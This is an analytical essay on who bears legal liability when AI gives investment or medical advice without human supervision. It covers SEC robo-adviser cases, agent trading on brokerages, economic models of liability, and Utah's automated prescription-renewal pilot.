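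It is less clear what the duty of care requires when well-tested software makes a rare mistake. Suppose a bug puts a retiree's savings into a very risky fund. She would argue that nobody could reasonably believe this was in her interest. The company might answer that it had good reason to trust its program, just as a hospital could defend itself by showing that it chose its dosing software carefully. No court appears to have settled this. If a court accepted the company's answer, automation would reduce the company's liability without changing its duty.

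One registration rule rewards companies for removing people from the advice process. Advisers managing less than about $100 million usually have to register with individual states. A small adviser can register once with the SEC instead if it advises all its clients through an interactive website where software generates the advice. It loses this option if its staff give clients their own individual advice. The rule saves the adviser paperwork but doesn't remove its fiduciary duty to its clients.

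Brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers, follow a different standard, Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to put retail customers' interests ahead of their own when making recommendations (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). The duty applies to each recommendation, so a broker generally doesn't have to monitor the account afterwards. The regulation doesn't apply when customers choose their own investments, so a broker has a good reason to argue that it never recommended anything.

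### What the SEC has punished

The SEC has brought cases against several companies that automate investment decisions. All four in the table settled without admitting or denying its findings.

| Company | Year | Penalty or settlement | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Schwab | 2022 | $187 million | Misled clients about why their portfolios held so much cash |
| Betterment | 2023 | $9 million | Misdescribed an automated tax service, which also had coding errors |
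| Two Sigma | 2025 | $90 million | Left known weaknesses in its investment models for years |
| Ally Invest | 2026 | $500,000 | Didn't properly disclose that its affiliates benefited from clients' cash |

Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees, but it swept clients' cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference in interest, according to Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022). Schwab claimed that sophisticated algorithms set the amount of cash, but the SEC's enforcement chief said the company had based it on how much money it wanted to make.

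The Ally case was similar but much smaller. Ally kept 30% of each client's money in cash in its default account, partly to make up for charging no advisory fee. It said it managed the accounts using modern portfolio theory, a mathematical method of balancing risk and return, but it used the method only for the other 70%. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* points out that the SEC made no finding of harm to investors. The penalty was about $6.25 for each of Ally's roughly 80,000 advisory clients.

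A human adviser who hid the same conflicts would have broken the same rules, so both cases support the idea that removing the human doesn't remove the duty. They offer little guidance, though, on what happens when software gives honest but bad advice. Stradley Ronon notes that all but one of the SEC's fiduciary cases under Chair Paul Atkins have relied on the duty to disclose conflicts, not on the broader duty that includes care.

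The Betterment and Two Sigma cases come closer to involving bad advice. Betterment's service sold losing investments to reduce clients' taxes, and problems with it cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Two Sigma, which runs hedge funds, repaid its clients $165 million on top of the penalty. The SEC brought both cases before Atkins took over.

In another case, a federal court entered a default judgment in June 2026 against a purported adviser over unsubstantiated statements in its registration form rather than advice, according to the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026).

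### Three prompts for a general chatbot

OpenAI and other makers of general chatbots can try to avoid all these duties by arguing that they aren't investment advisers. They might say that they don't give advice about securities for compensation, or that they are publishers. The Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

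The Supreme Court applied this exclusion in Lowe v. SEC, the newsletter case that AI companies can also cite for their free speech defense. Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an adviser after he was convicted of misappropriating a client's money and other offenses, but he kept publishing. The Court held that he could continue without registering because every subscriber got the same impersonal advice. The exclusion would not have protected him if he had advised subscribers individually.

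Suppose a 60-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether index funds usually do better than funds run by stock pickers. The chatbot would tell anyone much the same thing, so its answer resembles Lowe's newsletter. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot answers on demand rather than in regular issues, but regulators have little reason to pursue a company over an answer she could find in any personal finance book.

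She then says that she is 60, has $400,000 in savings and wants to retire in five years, and asks which funds to buy. The chatbot names three funds and a percentage for each. A robo-adviser collects similar information through a questionnaire and gives a similar answer, which the SEC treats as personal advice. It is hard to see why the chatbot's advice should be considered less personal because she gave the information in conversation. In SEC v. Park (2000), a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss a case against a stock picker who ran a website, partly because he allegedly answered members' questions individually.

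The compensation argument is also weak if she pays for the chatbot. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include any economic benefit, not just a separate fee for advice. A company would have a better argument for a free version without advertising, though the SEC could reply that free answers attract paying customers.

Finally, she connects the chatbot to her brokerage account. If she tells it to buy ten shares of a particular company, it carries out her decision and gives no advice. If she lets it decide how to invest the whole $400,000, it does what a portfolio manager does, and the publisher exclusion seems least plausible. In CFTC v. Vartuli (2000), a federal appeals court in New York upheld a registration requirement for a company selling software that signaled when to trade currency futures. The company had told customers to follow the signals mechanically, so the court didn't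 accept that the signals were protected speech. The case concerned commodities law, but an AI agent that places the trades itself leaves the customer even less to think about.

### Agents on brokerage platforms

Brokers already offer something like this last service. Public began letting customers use AI agents in March 2026, and Robinhood followed on 27 May with a version for shares, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood's customers can connect an agent built by another company. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says the broker doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and isn't responsible for losses from their decisions. Customers assume all the risk of the orders their agents place, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*.

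Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations, and Robinhood can say it made none because the agent chose the investment. The agent's developer can say that it isn't registered as an adviser and that Robinhood made the trade. If both are right, a customer who hands all her investment decisions to an agent may have less protection than one who asks a broker about a single fund.

Federal law voids agreements that waive a broker's duties under the securities laws, so the disclaimer can't release Robinhood from any of those duties that apply to it. The disclaimer helps only as evidence that a duty never arose. Robinhood has also been testing its own agent, which runs on another company's language model, and Robinhood's terms for that agent call it a "first-party experience". If that agent suggested a share, Robinhood would find it much harder to deny making a recommendation.

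In June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC to clarify these responsibilities. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's obligations, and when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on order sizes or approval before trades. They wrote that AI firms had so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework."

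### Getting the money back

Suppose the 60-year-old follows advice to put all her savings into a fund that triples the daily movements of technology shares. The shares fall, and she ends up with $200,000 less than a sensible portfolio would have left her. What she can recover depends on who gave the advice.

| Who gave the advice | Under the federal adviser and broker rules | Under other law |
|---|---|---|
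| Registered robo-adviser | Her fees | Damages for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty |
| Broker | Nothing directly | Damages through arbitration |
| General chatbot | Possibly her subscription | Damages for negligent misrepresentation, if the company owed her a duty |

In Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client can use the Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover the fees, but not investment losses. Our investor might get back $1,000 in fees from the robo-adviser. If a court decided that a chatbot company had acted as an unregistered adviser, she might get back her $240 subscription.

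A client's main claim against a robo-adviser comes from state law. She can argue that it breached its fiduciary duty by recommending something very unsuitable, and the economic loss rule generally doesn't block such a claim. She would have much the same claim against a firm of human advisers. Many advisers' contracts send these disputes to arbitration.

Regulation Best Interest doesn't create a right to sue, but a customer can bring a claim against a broker in arbitration and use the regulation to show what the broker should have done. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, requires its members to arbitrate if a customer asks. Customers can't use this rule to force an AI company to arbitrate if it isn't a member.

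Her best claim against the chatbot company is probably negligent misrepresentation, but she would have to overcome some old decisions about financial news. In Daniel v. Dow Jones (1987), an investor who paid for an electronic news service lost money after relying on a report that didn't say its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York judge rejected his claim because, like any newspaper reader, he had no special relationship with the company. Our investor could answer that Dow Jones hadn't asked for the man's age and savings and then told him what to buy. That argument seems good, at least for the second and third prompts, but it remains untested.

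She could also sue for securities fraud, but would have to show that the company intended to deceive her or, in most courts, was at least reckless. A chatbot's error alone doesn't meet that standard.

The large difference in liability is therefore between registered and unregistered companies, not between firms with and without human advisers.

### What regulators have decided

The SEC has no special rule for AI advice. In 2023 it proposed making advisers and brokers eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest, not just disclose them, in software that predicts or guides investors' behavior. In March 2025, SEC commissioner Peirce asked how the agency could stop AI rules from quickly becoming outdated (Peirce, 2025). The agency withdrew the proposal that June. Foster and Sherman want the SEC to revisit it, but the proposal applied only to registered firms, so reviving it wouldn't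 by itself cover general chatbots.

For now, the SEC applies existing duties to firms' use of AI. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) reports that the agency's examiners plan to check in fiscal 2027 whether that use is consistent with firms' fiduciary duty. The agency's document calls AI "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*). Randall also quotes a compliance lawyer, Leila Shaver, who says the SEC requires a human to review anything a firm creates with AI. That can't be true of all automated advice, since registered robo-advisers assign portfolios without a person checking each one.

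Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has been more encouraging about AI but hasn't answered the main question. In January 2026, speaking about how advisers vote clients' shares, he said that AI that can both advise and execute shouldn't replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026)). In February, according to the law firm Cadwalader, he said it was still an open question whether a model would have to register as an investment adviser.

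Daly also said that liability concerns were slowing the adoption of AI in investment management, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for removing the supervisor, but it makes sense for registered firms, which stay responsible for whatever the AI does. Daly's remark is only an official's impression of the industry, so it doesn't show how much liability matters compared with cost or accuracy.

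FINRA likewise has no separate liability rule for AI. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 report, says that FINRA's rules are technologically neutral and that firms must have a reasonable system of supervision. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", a person who checks the agent's work, but doesn't require one for every answer. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that, by FINRA's 2027 report, 25% of member firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested safeguards for agents include keeping them out of trading and payment systems. Robinhood, by contrast, lets customers connect outside agents to trade.

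Britain gives investors a stronger claim against authorised firms than the United States does. A private investor can sue an authorised firm for losses caused by breaking the financial regulator's rules on suitable advice, or complain to a free ombudsman service. Those rules bind only authorised firms, so the difference in liability between them and an unregistered chatbot company may be even larger than in the United States. The regulator has also designed a service called "targeted support", starting in April 2026, which lets authorised firms make suggestions to groups of similar customers without fully assessing each person. This could make it cheaper for a regulated firm to answer the question about age and savings, and give people less reason to ask an unregulated chatbot.

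### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that AI developers should stay outside these rules when it opposed the FAIRR Act, a Senate bill. The bill would make AI providers liable when people use their tools in ways that break securities law, unless the providers take reasonable preventive steps. Cato applies the standard economic test from accident law, which places liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

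Cato thinks that when a registered firm uses a general AI model, the firm can prevent violations most cheaply, because it has a compliance team and knows what it is using the model for. This is persuasive, since a robo-adviser that builds its service on OpenAI's model knows its clients' finances and can test the recommendations before it sells them. OpenAI may not know who the clients are or what the robo-adviser has promised them.

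Cato makes the same argument about individual users, saying that legal advice about one specific activity will usually cost less than designing a program to prevent every possible violation. That may be right for someone who asks an AI to help manipulate a share price, because that user knows what they are trying to do. It works much less well for our 60-year-old, who would have to protect herself by hiring the adviser she was trying to do without. She isn't breaking securities law, and she asked the chatbot because she didn't know which funds were suitable.

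The comparison also leaves out how many people use the same model. In a hypothetical case, if a million users each paid $500 to have a professional check their chatbot's advice, they would spend $500 million. If the developer could prevent most of the same mistakes for $50 million, it would be the cheaper avoider, even though that is 100,000 times the cost of one consultation.

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a different test in 1972. They asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison. A developer can measure how often its model recommends far too risky funds to people near retirement, while a user sees only her own conversation.

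Cato's stronger objection is that liability for everything an AI produces could make developers withdraw useful services. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks full liability would probably bankrupt AI providers. But Congress could impose a duty only for personal investment recommendations, or only for agents with control over an account, and exempt answers to the question about index funds.

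When an AI agent trades, the easiest precaution may depend on the kind of mistake. The developer can train the agent not to put a retiree's savings into one volatile fund. The broker can stop an order that would spend the whole account, without knowing how the agent works. The customer can set a spending limit, but she probably can't tell whether the agent has misunderstood a company's accounts. Robinhood's terms make her bear the losses from all these mistakes.

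## Economic models of liability and supervision

Robinhood's terms settle in advance who bears the loss from an agent's bad trade. A company choosing between supervised and fully automated advice has to estimate such losses for thousands of cases at once. Its expected liability cost is

N × h × q × D

where N is the number of cases, h the number of harmful errors per case, q the chance that a harm leads to a payment by the company, and D the average payment. Better software or better doctors reduce h. The rules on duties, defects, economic loss and disclaimers mostly affect q and D.

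### Fewer injuries, more liability

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a clinic answers 100,000 questions about medication a year and pays an average of $300,000 for each harm that leads to payment. The software alone makes 5 harmful errors in every 10,000 cases, and doctors who check its answers reduce that to 3. But patients find it easier to win against a clinic whose doctor approved the answer, so 3% of harms lead to payment when doctors check the answers, compared with only 1% when the software works alone.

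| | Fully automated | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 50 | 30 |
| Chance that a harm leads to payment | 1% | 3% |
| Expected liability cost | $150,000 | $270,000 |
| Review at $10 per case | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $1,270,000 |

Automation harms 20 more patients but reduces the clinic's liability costs by $120,000. That saving disappears once 1.8% of the harms from automated advice lead to payment, so a fairly small improvement in patients' chances of being paid would reverse it.

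The reversal wouldn't bring the doctors back, because their reviews cost $1 million. Lower liability accounts for only about 11% of what the clinic saves by automating. If 3% of harms led to payment with or without doctors, the clinic would pay $450,000 in liability without them, but automation would still be $820,000 cheaper overall. The doctors would pay for themselves only if about one harm in six led to payment under both arrangements.

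Yet the supervisors are well worth employing. They prevent 20 injuries for $1 million, or $50,000 per injury, while each injury costs the patient $300,000 if payments match losses. The clinic has little reason to hire them because it pays for so few of the injuries. In this example, the low chance of payment under both arrangements matters more than the difference between them.

The law would have more influence under different assumptions. If both error rates were ten times higher, the liability gap would be $1.2 million, more than the cost of review. The gap would also exceed the cost of review if each check took 30 seconds and cost $1, though such a quick check probably wouldn't prevent 20 injuries. The formula leaves out the cost of defending claims that fail, which could favor either arrangement.

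### Who keeps the saving?

The clinic saves $1.12 million a year by dropping its doctors, before paying anything extra for software that can work alone. If only one company sells such software, the company can charge almost that much for it and the clinic will still buy. If several developers compete, the clinic keeps more of the savings. If clinics compete too, some of the savings go to patients through lower fees.

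So the fourth premise, that the deployer keeps the saving, holds best for a company that builds its own AI and has few rivals. But the argument for removing the supervisor can hold even if that premise is false. A developer that takes most of the saving through the price it charges has a strong reason to promote automation, and it only needs to leave the clinic enough of the saving to get it to agree.

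Removing the supervising doctor also deprives the developer of its best defense. *Explainability matters* (2025) predicts that the developer's liability will grow as a result. A developer that expects this will charge more for software that operates unsupervised.

Contracts can move the cost again. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. If the developer indemnifies the clinic, the developer bears the $150,000 and will probably add it to the price. If the clinic instead signs the kind of contract Tschider expects developers to demand, it bears the developer's losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that contracts allocate losses between the deployer and the provider, but not to the person harmed. The patient didn't sign the indemnity, so it doesn't stop her from suing either company.

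An indemnity can also affect how safe the product is. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that such a promise attracts customers and commits Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement, since it will have to pay for its failures.

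If the clinic is insured, its saving depends on how the insurer sets the premium. An insurer that charges by the number of doctors will charge less as soon as they leave, whether or not patients are safer. An insurer with no claims history for automated advice might keep the premium the same, in which case the clinic saves wages but nothing on liability. The insurer would pass on the $120,000 only if it based the premium on the clinic's own expected payments.

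A company with few assets may save even more, because it can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a startup worth $2 million runs a medical chatbot, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update injures 200 people, causing $300,000 of harm to each. The expected harm is $600,000, but the startup can lose at most $2 million, so its expected loss is only $20,000. This problem is worse for software than for doctors, because one fault can reach every user at once.

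One remedy is to make the manufacturer pay whatever an insolvent user of its product can't. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, attribute this idea to the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who studied products whose users injure other people. As they describe Hay and Spier's model, making users solely liable works well when users can pay in full, because they then take proper care and demand safe products. If the remedy were applied to AI advice, a developer that sold its model to the startup would have a reason to ask whether the startup could pay its victims. The remedy does nothing if the developer is insolvent too.

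### Models in which a person always decides

Many formal economic models of how liability affects the use of AI assume that a person makes every final decision. In these models, liability can change how carefully that person checks the AI, but it can't lead anyone to remove that person. The models are therefore more useful for explaining nominal oversight than for testing the claim about full automation.

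In Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI and sells it to a user, such as a doctor. The AI predicts whether the patient is ill, and the doctor decides how hard to think about whether treatment would help. A wrong decision harms someone else, and the law divides the cost of that harm between the doctor and the manufacturer. The doctor increases her effort until a little more would cost her more than

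s × w × L

where s is her share of the liability, w the chance that she thinks the AI is wrong, and L the loss that the extra effort would avoid if it is wrong.

If the doctor judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable gives the best result. She makes the right effort, and she will pay more for a more accurate AI, so the manufacturer also invests the right amount. The model then adds automation bias, here meaning that the doctor trusts the AI too much. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but she thinks it is wrong 2% of the time, she values extra effort at only a fifth of its true value, or a tenth if she also bears only half the liability.

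Shifting liability to the manufacturer therefore directly reduces how much doctors think. It can still help, since a manufacturer paid according to what doctors believe may invest the wrong amount in accuracy. If doctors overestimate how much each improvement helps, the manufacturer invests too much. Giving it some of the liability then makes the AI less accurate, which can lead doctors to check more carefully. The benefit depends on how large doctors' bias is and how it changes with accuracy, which a legislature is unlikely to know.

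In *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022), an earlier version of the model, Obidzinski and Oytana instead favored holding the manufacturer liable only when its AI falls below a minimum quality, because the manufacturer will then generally build an AI of the right quality. By 2025 they were more doubtful, because courts may not know the right minimum or be able to tell how much a manufacturer invested. A minimum also can't stop a manufacturer from investing too much.

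#### Who should pay for a hallucination?

De Chiara, at the University of Barcelona, and his co-authors compare liability for an AI's developer with liability for its operator, the person who uses it to make a decision. In a revision under the same title, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) present the operator as an expert, such as a doctor choosing between an established drug and surgery. The drug is safe. Surgery benefits the doctor more but may harm the patient, which would also damage the doctor's reputation. An AI recommends one of the two. Its advice is always right unless it hallucinates, in which case the advice is no better than chance. The doctor can pay to check for a hallucination, but the check sometimes misses one.

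The 2025 version includes a numerical illustration. Surgery gives the doctor a benefit of 4. It has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 20, which also costs the doctor 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. If the doctor is liable, the model's formulas give these choices when the AI recommends surgery:

- If the AI is reliable less than about 14% of the time, the doctor ignores it and prescribes the drug.
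- Between 14% and 89%, she checks the recommendation, and operates only if she finds no hallucination.
- Above 89%, she operates without checking.

These are also the best choices for society, because she bears all the costs of her decision. If the developer is liable instead, she operates whenever the AI recommends it and never checks, because her expected loss of reputation is at most 1.2, much less than the benefit of 4.

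In this model, if the doctor is liable and the developer isn't, the developer invests nothing in reliability, because the doctor can't see how much it invested and so won't pay extra for it. The best rule therefore changes as AI improves. With the same numbers, making the doctor liable produces more total profit than making the developer liable until the technology's starting reliability reaches about 65%, after which the reverse is true. Total profit also measures social welfare here, because someone pays for every harm.

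De Chiara and colleagues also find that making the developer liable can reduce the use of AI, which is surprising because it relieves doctors of the risk. They argue that a doctor who cares about her reputation may avoid the AI because she knows she won't bother to check it. This explanation doesn't seem to work, because a doctor who is no longer liable could still check the advice as she did before and would be at least as well off. If checked advice was worth using when she was liable, it should still be worth using at the same price.

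The finding is better supported if it is explained by the developer's decision whether to sell. In the illustration, when starting reliability is between about 14% and 23%, doctors would buy the AI and check it if they were liable. If the developer were liable instead, it wouldn't sell the AI, because doctors would stop checking it and the damages would exceed what doctors would pay for it. Developer liability can therefore keep poor AI off the market even when careful doctors could have used it well.

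The paper also considers a rule under which the developer is liable only if the doctor checked the AI's advice. This rule can reward checks that don't affect her decision if a court can verify that she checked but not what she found. When her reputation matters little, she pays for the check to escape liability and then operates even if it reveals a hallucination, so the check costs money and prevents no harm. With the same numbers, she would do this until the AI was about 95% reliable.

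The case most relevant to consumer chatbots is the one in which the person making the decision also suffers all the harm. De Chiara and colleagues note that the result is then the same as if the law made that person liable. The epilepsy patient who asked a chatbot at home is in this position, and she can't check the schedule effectively. Making the operator liable can be the better rule in the model only when it leads to worthwhile checking, so in her case it is better to make the developer liable.

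#### When the AI decides which cases get a review

A hospital might ask a doctor to study closely only the cases that the AI's advice suggests are doubtful. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider whose algorithm scores each case. The provider sends advice based on the score to a person who makes the final decision, can pay to review the case, and shares the cost of mistakes.

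Starting a review takes effort, so the advice affects both whether a person reviews a case and what they decide. The provider therefore benefits from designing its advice around the point at which a review becomes worthwhile, which can mean hiding useful detail. For example, suppose a radiologist without time for a review would treat patients whose chance of a bleed is above 50% and send the others home. The software might give scans scored at 45% and 55% the same label, even though the radiologist, if shown the scores, would have sent the first patient home and treated the second.

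Yang finds that a person and an algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even if the person has no automation bias. A hospital that saw this might blame its doctors and remove them, when the real problem was the design of the advice. Shifting liability towards the person reduces the distortion, but it also makes the supervisor more expensive for an employer that has to pay for the supervisor's mistakes.

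#### Making the manufacturer pay when everyone was careful

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which a careless operator pays for the harm a robot causes. If the operator was careful but the victim wasn't, the victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. For example, a surgeon would be liable for using a robot on the wrong patient, but the manufacturer would be liable if the robot cut out healthy tissue even though the surgeon was careful.

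Operators and victims then have a reason to be careful, and the manufacturer has a reason to invest in safety. Suppose a manufacturer that spends r million dollars on safety research expects to pay 100/r million dollars for accidents. Its total cost is lowest when it spends $10 million on research and expects to pay another $10 million for accidents. Spending an eleventh million on research would reduce the expected accident payments by only about $0.9 million.

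Careful operators pay nothing for accidents under this rule, so they use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could charge a per-use fee that includes the expected cost of accidents. In the clinic example, a developer that had to pay for every harm would need to add $150 per case to its fee for automated advice, but only $90 if doctors checked the answers. The clinic would then pay $10 for a review because it would lower the fee by $60.

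They expressly exclude robots that need no human, so their results don't show when a deployer would remove its staff. If it did, they say, the operator's care would no longer matter under their rule, and the manufacturer would pay for every accident unless the victim had been careless. A developer therefore couldn't reduce its liability under that rule by removing the professional.

### Models in which the person can be removed

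The models that come closest to testing the claim are mostly about cars. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models people who can drive themselves or buy a fully autonomous car. Buying one saves them the effort of driving carefully and shifts liability to the manufacturer. The paper finds that making both drivers and manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness works better than a negligence rule, partly because it encourages people to buy autonomous cars.

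This supports part of the argument for removing the supervisor, since liability for human mistakes can be a reason to automate. But the car's manufacturer takes on the liability that the driver gives up, while a company that replaces its doctors with its own chatbot gains only if patients are less likely to recover damages.

Obidzinski and Oytana partly model removal in their 2024 paper. The manufacturer chooses how many situations its AI can handle alone, and the user steps in for the rest. Users pay less attention as they step in less often, so each intervention becomes more dangerous. The paper gives an example in which the manufacturer sells to everyone at a low price:

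| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the user must step in | 60% | 20% |
| Expected harm when the user steps in | 20 | 30 |
| Total cost to society | 41 | 39 |
| Manufacturer's profit if the user is liable | 11 | 7 |
| Manufacturer's profit if the manufacturer is liable | −1 | 1 |

High autonomy is better for society, but the manufacturer chooses it only when held liable. More liability for the manufacturer therefore leads to less human involvement here, which is the reverse of the worry about chatbots.

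The result depends on the price staying low. A quarter of the users don't realize that they will become inattentive, so they undervalue the AI. The manufacturer could raise the price and sell only to the other users. By the example's figures, a liable manufacturer would earn 5.5 by selling them the low-autonomy version, which is more than it could earn from the high-autonomy version at either price. Liability would then reduce the number of people using the AI without increasing its autonomy.

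Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about liability and autonomy. In their model, companies can give AI too much autonomy, and making them pay damages greater than the harm from ordinary accidents can reduce that autonomy. The extra damages help because AI may also cause a disaster too large for any company to pay for in full.

The two models probably differ because of their assumptions about whether AI can cause harm. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that only people cause harm, so the risk of injury disappears in every case the AI takes over. Chen and Hua assume that AI can injure people too. We therefore can't tell from economic theory in general whether more liability for developers would keep professionals involved, because that depends on whether removing them would increase or reduce the harm that developers have to pay for.

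*Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a robot that switches between working alone, when product liability applies to its manufacturer, and working under a person, when ordinary tort law applies to its user. The manufacturer's research determines how often the robot can work alone. The manufacturer maintains the robot properly and the user takes proper care whether each body of law uses strict liability or negligence. But under any combination of these rules, the manufacturer may invest too much or too little in research, so rules that lead to proper care in each mode don't ensure that the robot works alone as often as it should.

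That result assumes that courts know which mode the robot was in, set the right standard of care and award full compensation when someone is liable. Obidzinski and Oytana go further by assuming that the manufacturer and the user together bear the whole cost of every harm. Neither model includes the difference that produced the result in the clinic example, where patients were three times as likely to be compensated if a doctor was involved.

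Suppose we change Obidzinski and Oytana's example so that the manufacturer is liable but pays for only a fraction f of the harm, because many victims can't prove their case. At the low price, its profit is 11 − 12f with low autonomy and 7 − 6f with high autonomy, so it chooses high autonomy only if f is above two-thirds. Weak claims reduce automation here because inattentive users cause all the harm, and a manufacturer that pays for little of it has little reason to replace them. In the clinic example, weak claims increase automation because patients' claims are weakest when the machine works alone.

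## What deployers and insurers have done

The fifth premise of the argument for removing the supervisor is that deployers act on differences in liability. Economic models can't test this. However, a few companies have tried to remove the doctor from a medical decision, and their contracts and insurance give some evidence of how much liability mattered to them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company testing an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews prescriptions. The service launched in January 2026, at $4 per renewal according to Techdatorom (2026).

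A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in her health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions, and excludes controlled substances. The software can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Lamotrigine isn't on the list, so the software couldn't have written the schedule in the epilepsy example.

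The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out how the doctors would withdraw:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Check 5–10% of renewals each month |

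Utah later lengthened the first phase. Each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own and the state's approval before it can move to the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Alan Smith, who heads the board, said they had learned of it from the news (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He pointed out that the pilot's drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused, because a doctor was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce 2026, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*). It has since removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat.

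In the early data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's board presentation *Healthcare AI*. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If the 28% share doesn't fall, more than a quarter of requests will still need a doctor in the third phase, which would limit Doctronic's savings on wages.

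It is unclear whether fully automated renewals have begun. In July 2026 doctors were still approving every refill, and Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to automate fully soon. The agreement's first year ended in October, and neither an extension nor a move to the second phase has been confirmed. Doctors may therefore still be supervising the AI's advice in the country's best-known experiment in automated prescribing. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said that doctors were in the loop in the first phase, "but the AI is still doing all the work" (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

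Utah has since approved other pilots, including one in October 2026 that allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, two doctors must independently approve each prescription. Nolla could hardly make money at that price while paying both doctors, so it probably expects to stop paying them.

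### Who answers for a bad renewal?

Utah waived its licensing rules for Doctronic but did not change tort law, so injured patients keep every legal remedy they had before. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorize renewals. It also agreed not to discipline the doctor named on a renewal, provided the doctor has no other role and never deals with the patient directly. Doctronic promised to cover any losses the policy office and the licensing division suffer because of the pilot.

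In the later phases, each renewal will carry the name of a doctor who usually hasn't seen it before it reaches the pharmacy. The state says in its published answers that licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged, which seems inconsistent with the signed agreement. But the waiver wouldn't stop a patient from suing the doctor for malpractice. Richard Anderson, the malpractice insurer's chief executive, expects such suits when AI care goes wrong: "Somewhere in that loop is a human physician, and that physician will be sued" (Medical Economics). A doctor who allows her name on thousands of renewals she hasn't read would have a weak defense.

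It is less certain that the patient could hold Doctronic responsible for the software's own mistakes. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who co-wrote the review of software injury cases, said courts hadn't settled this question, mainly because hardly anyone had brought it to them (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)). Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Saag describes the policy as holding the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician (*AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*). The policy makes it more likely that there will be money to pay a successful claim. But liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company legally owes, so a patient might still have to convince a court that Doctronic is liable for the software's mistakes.

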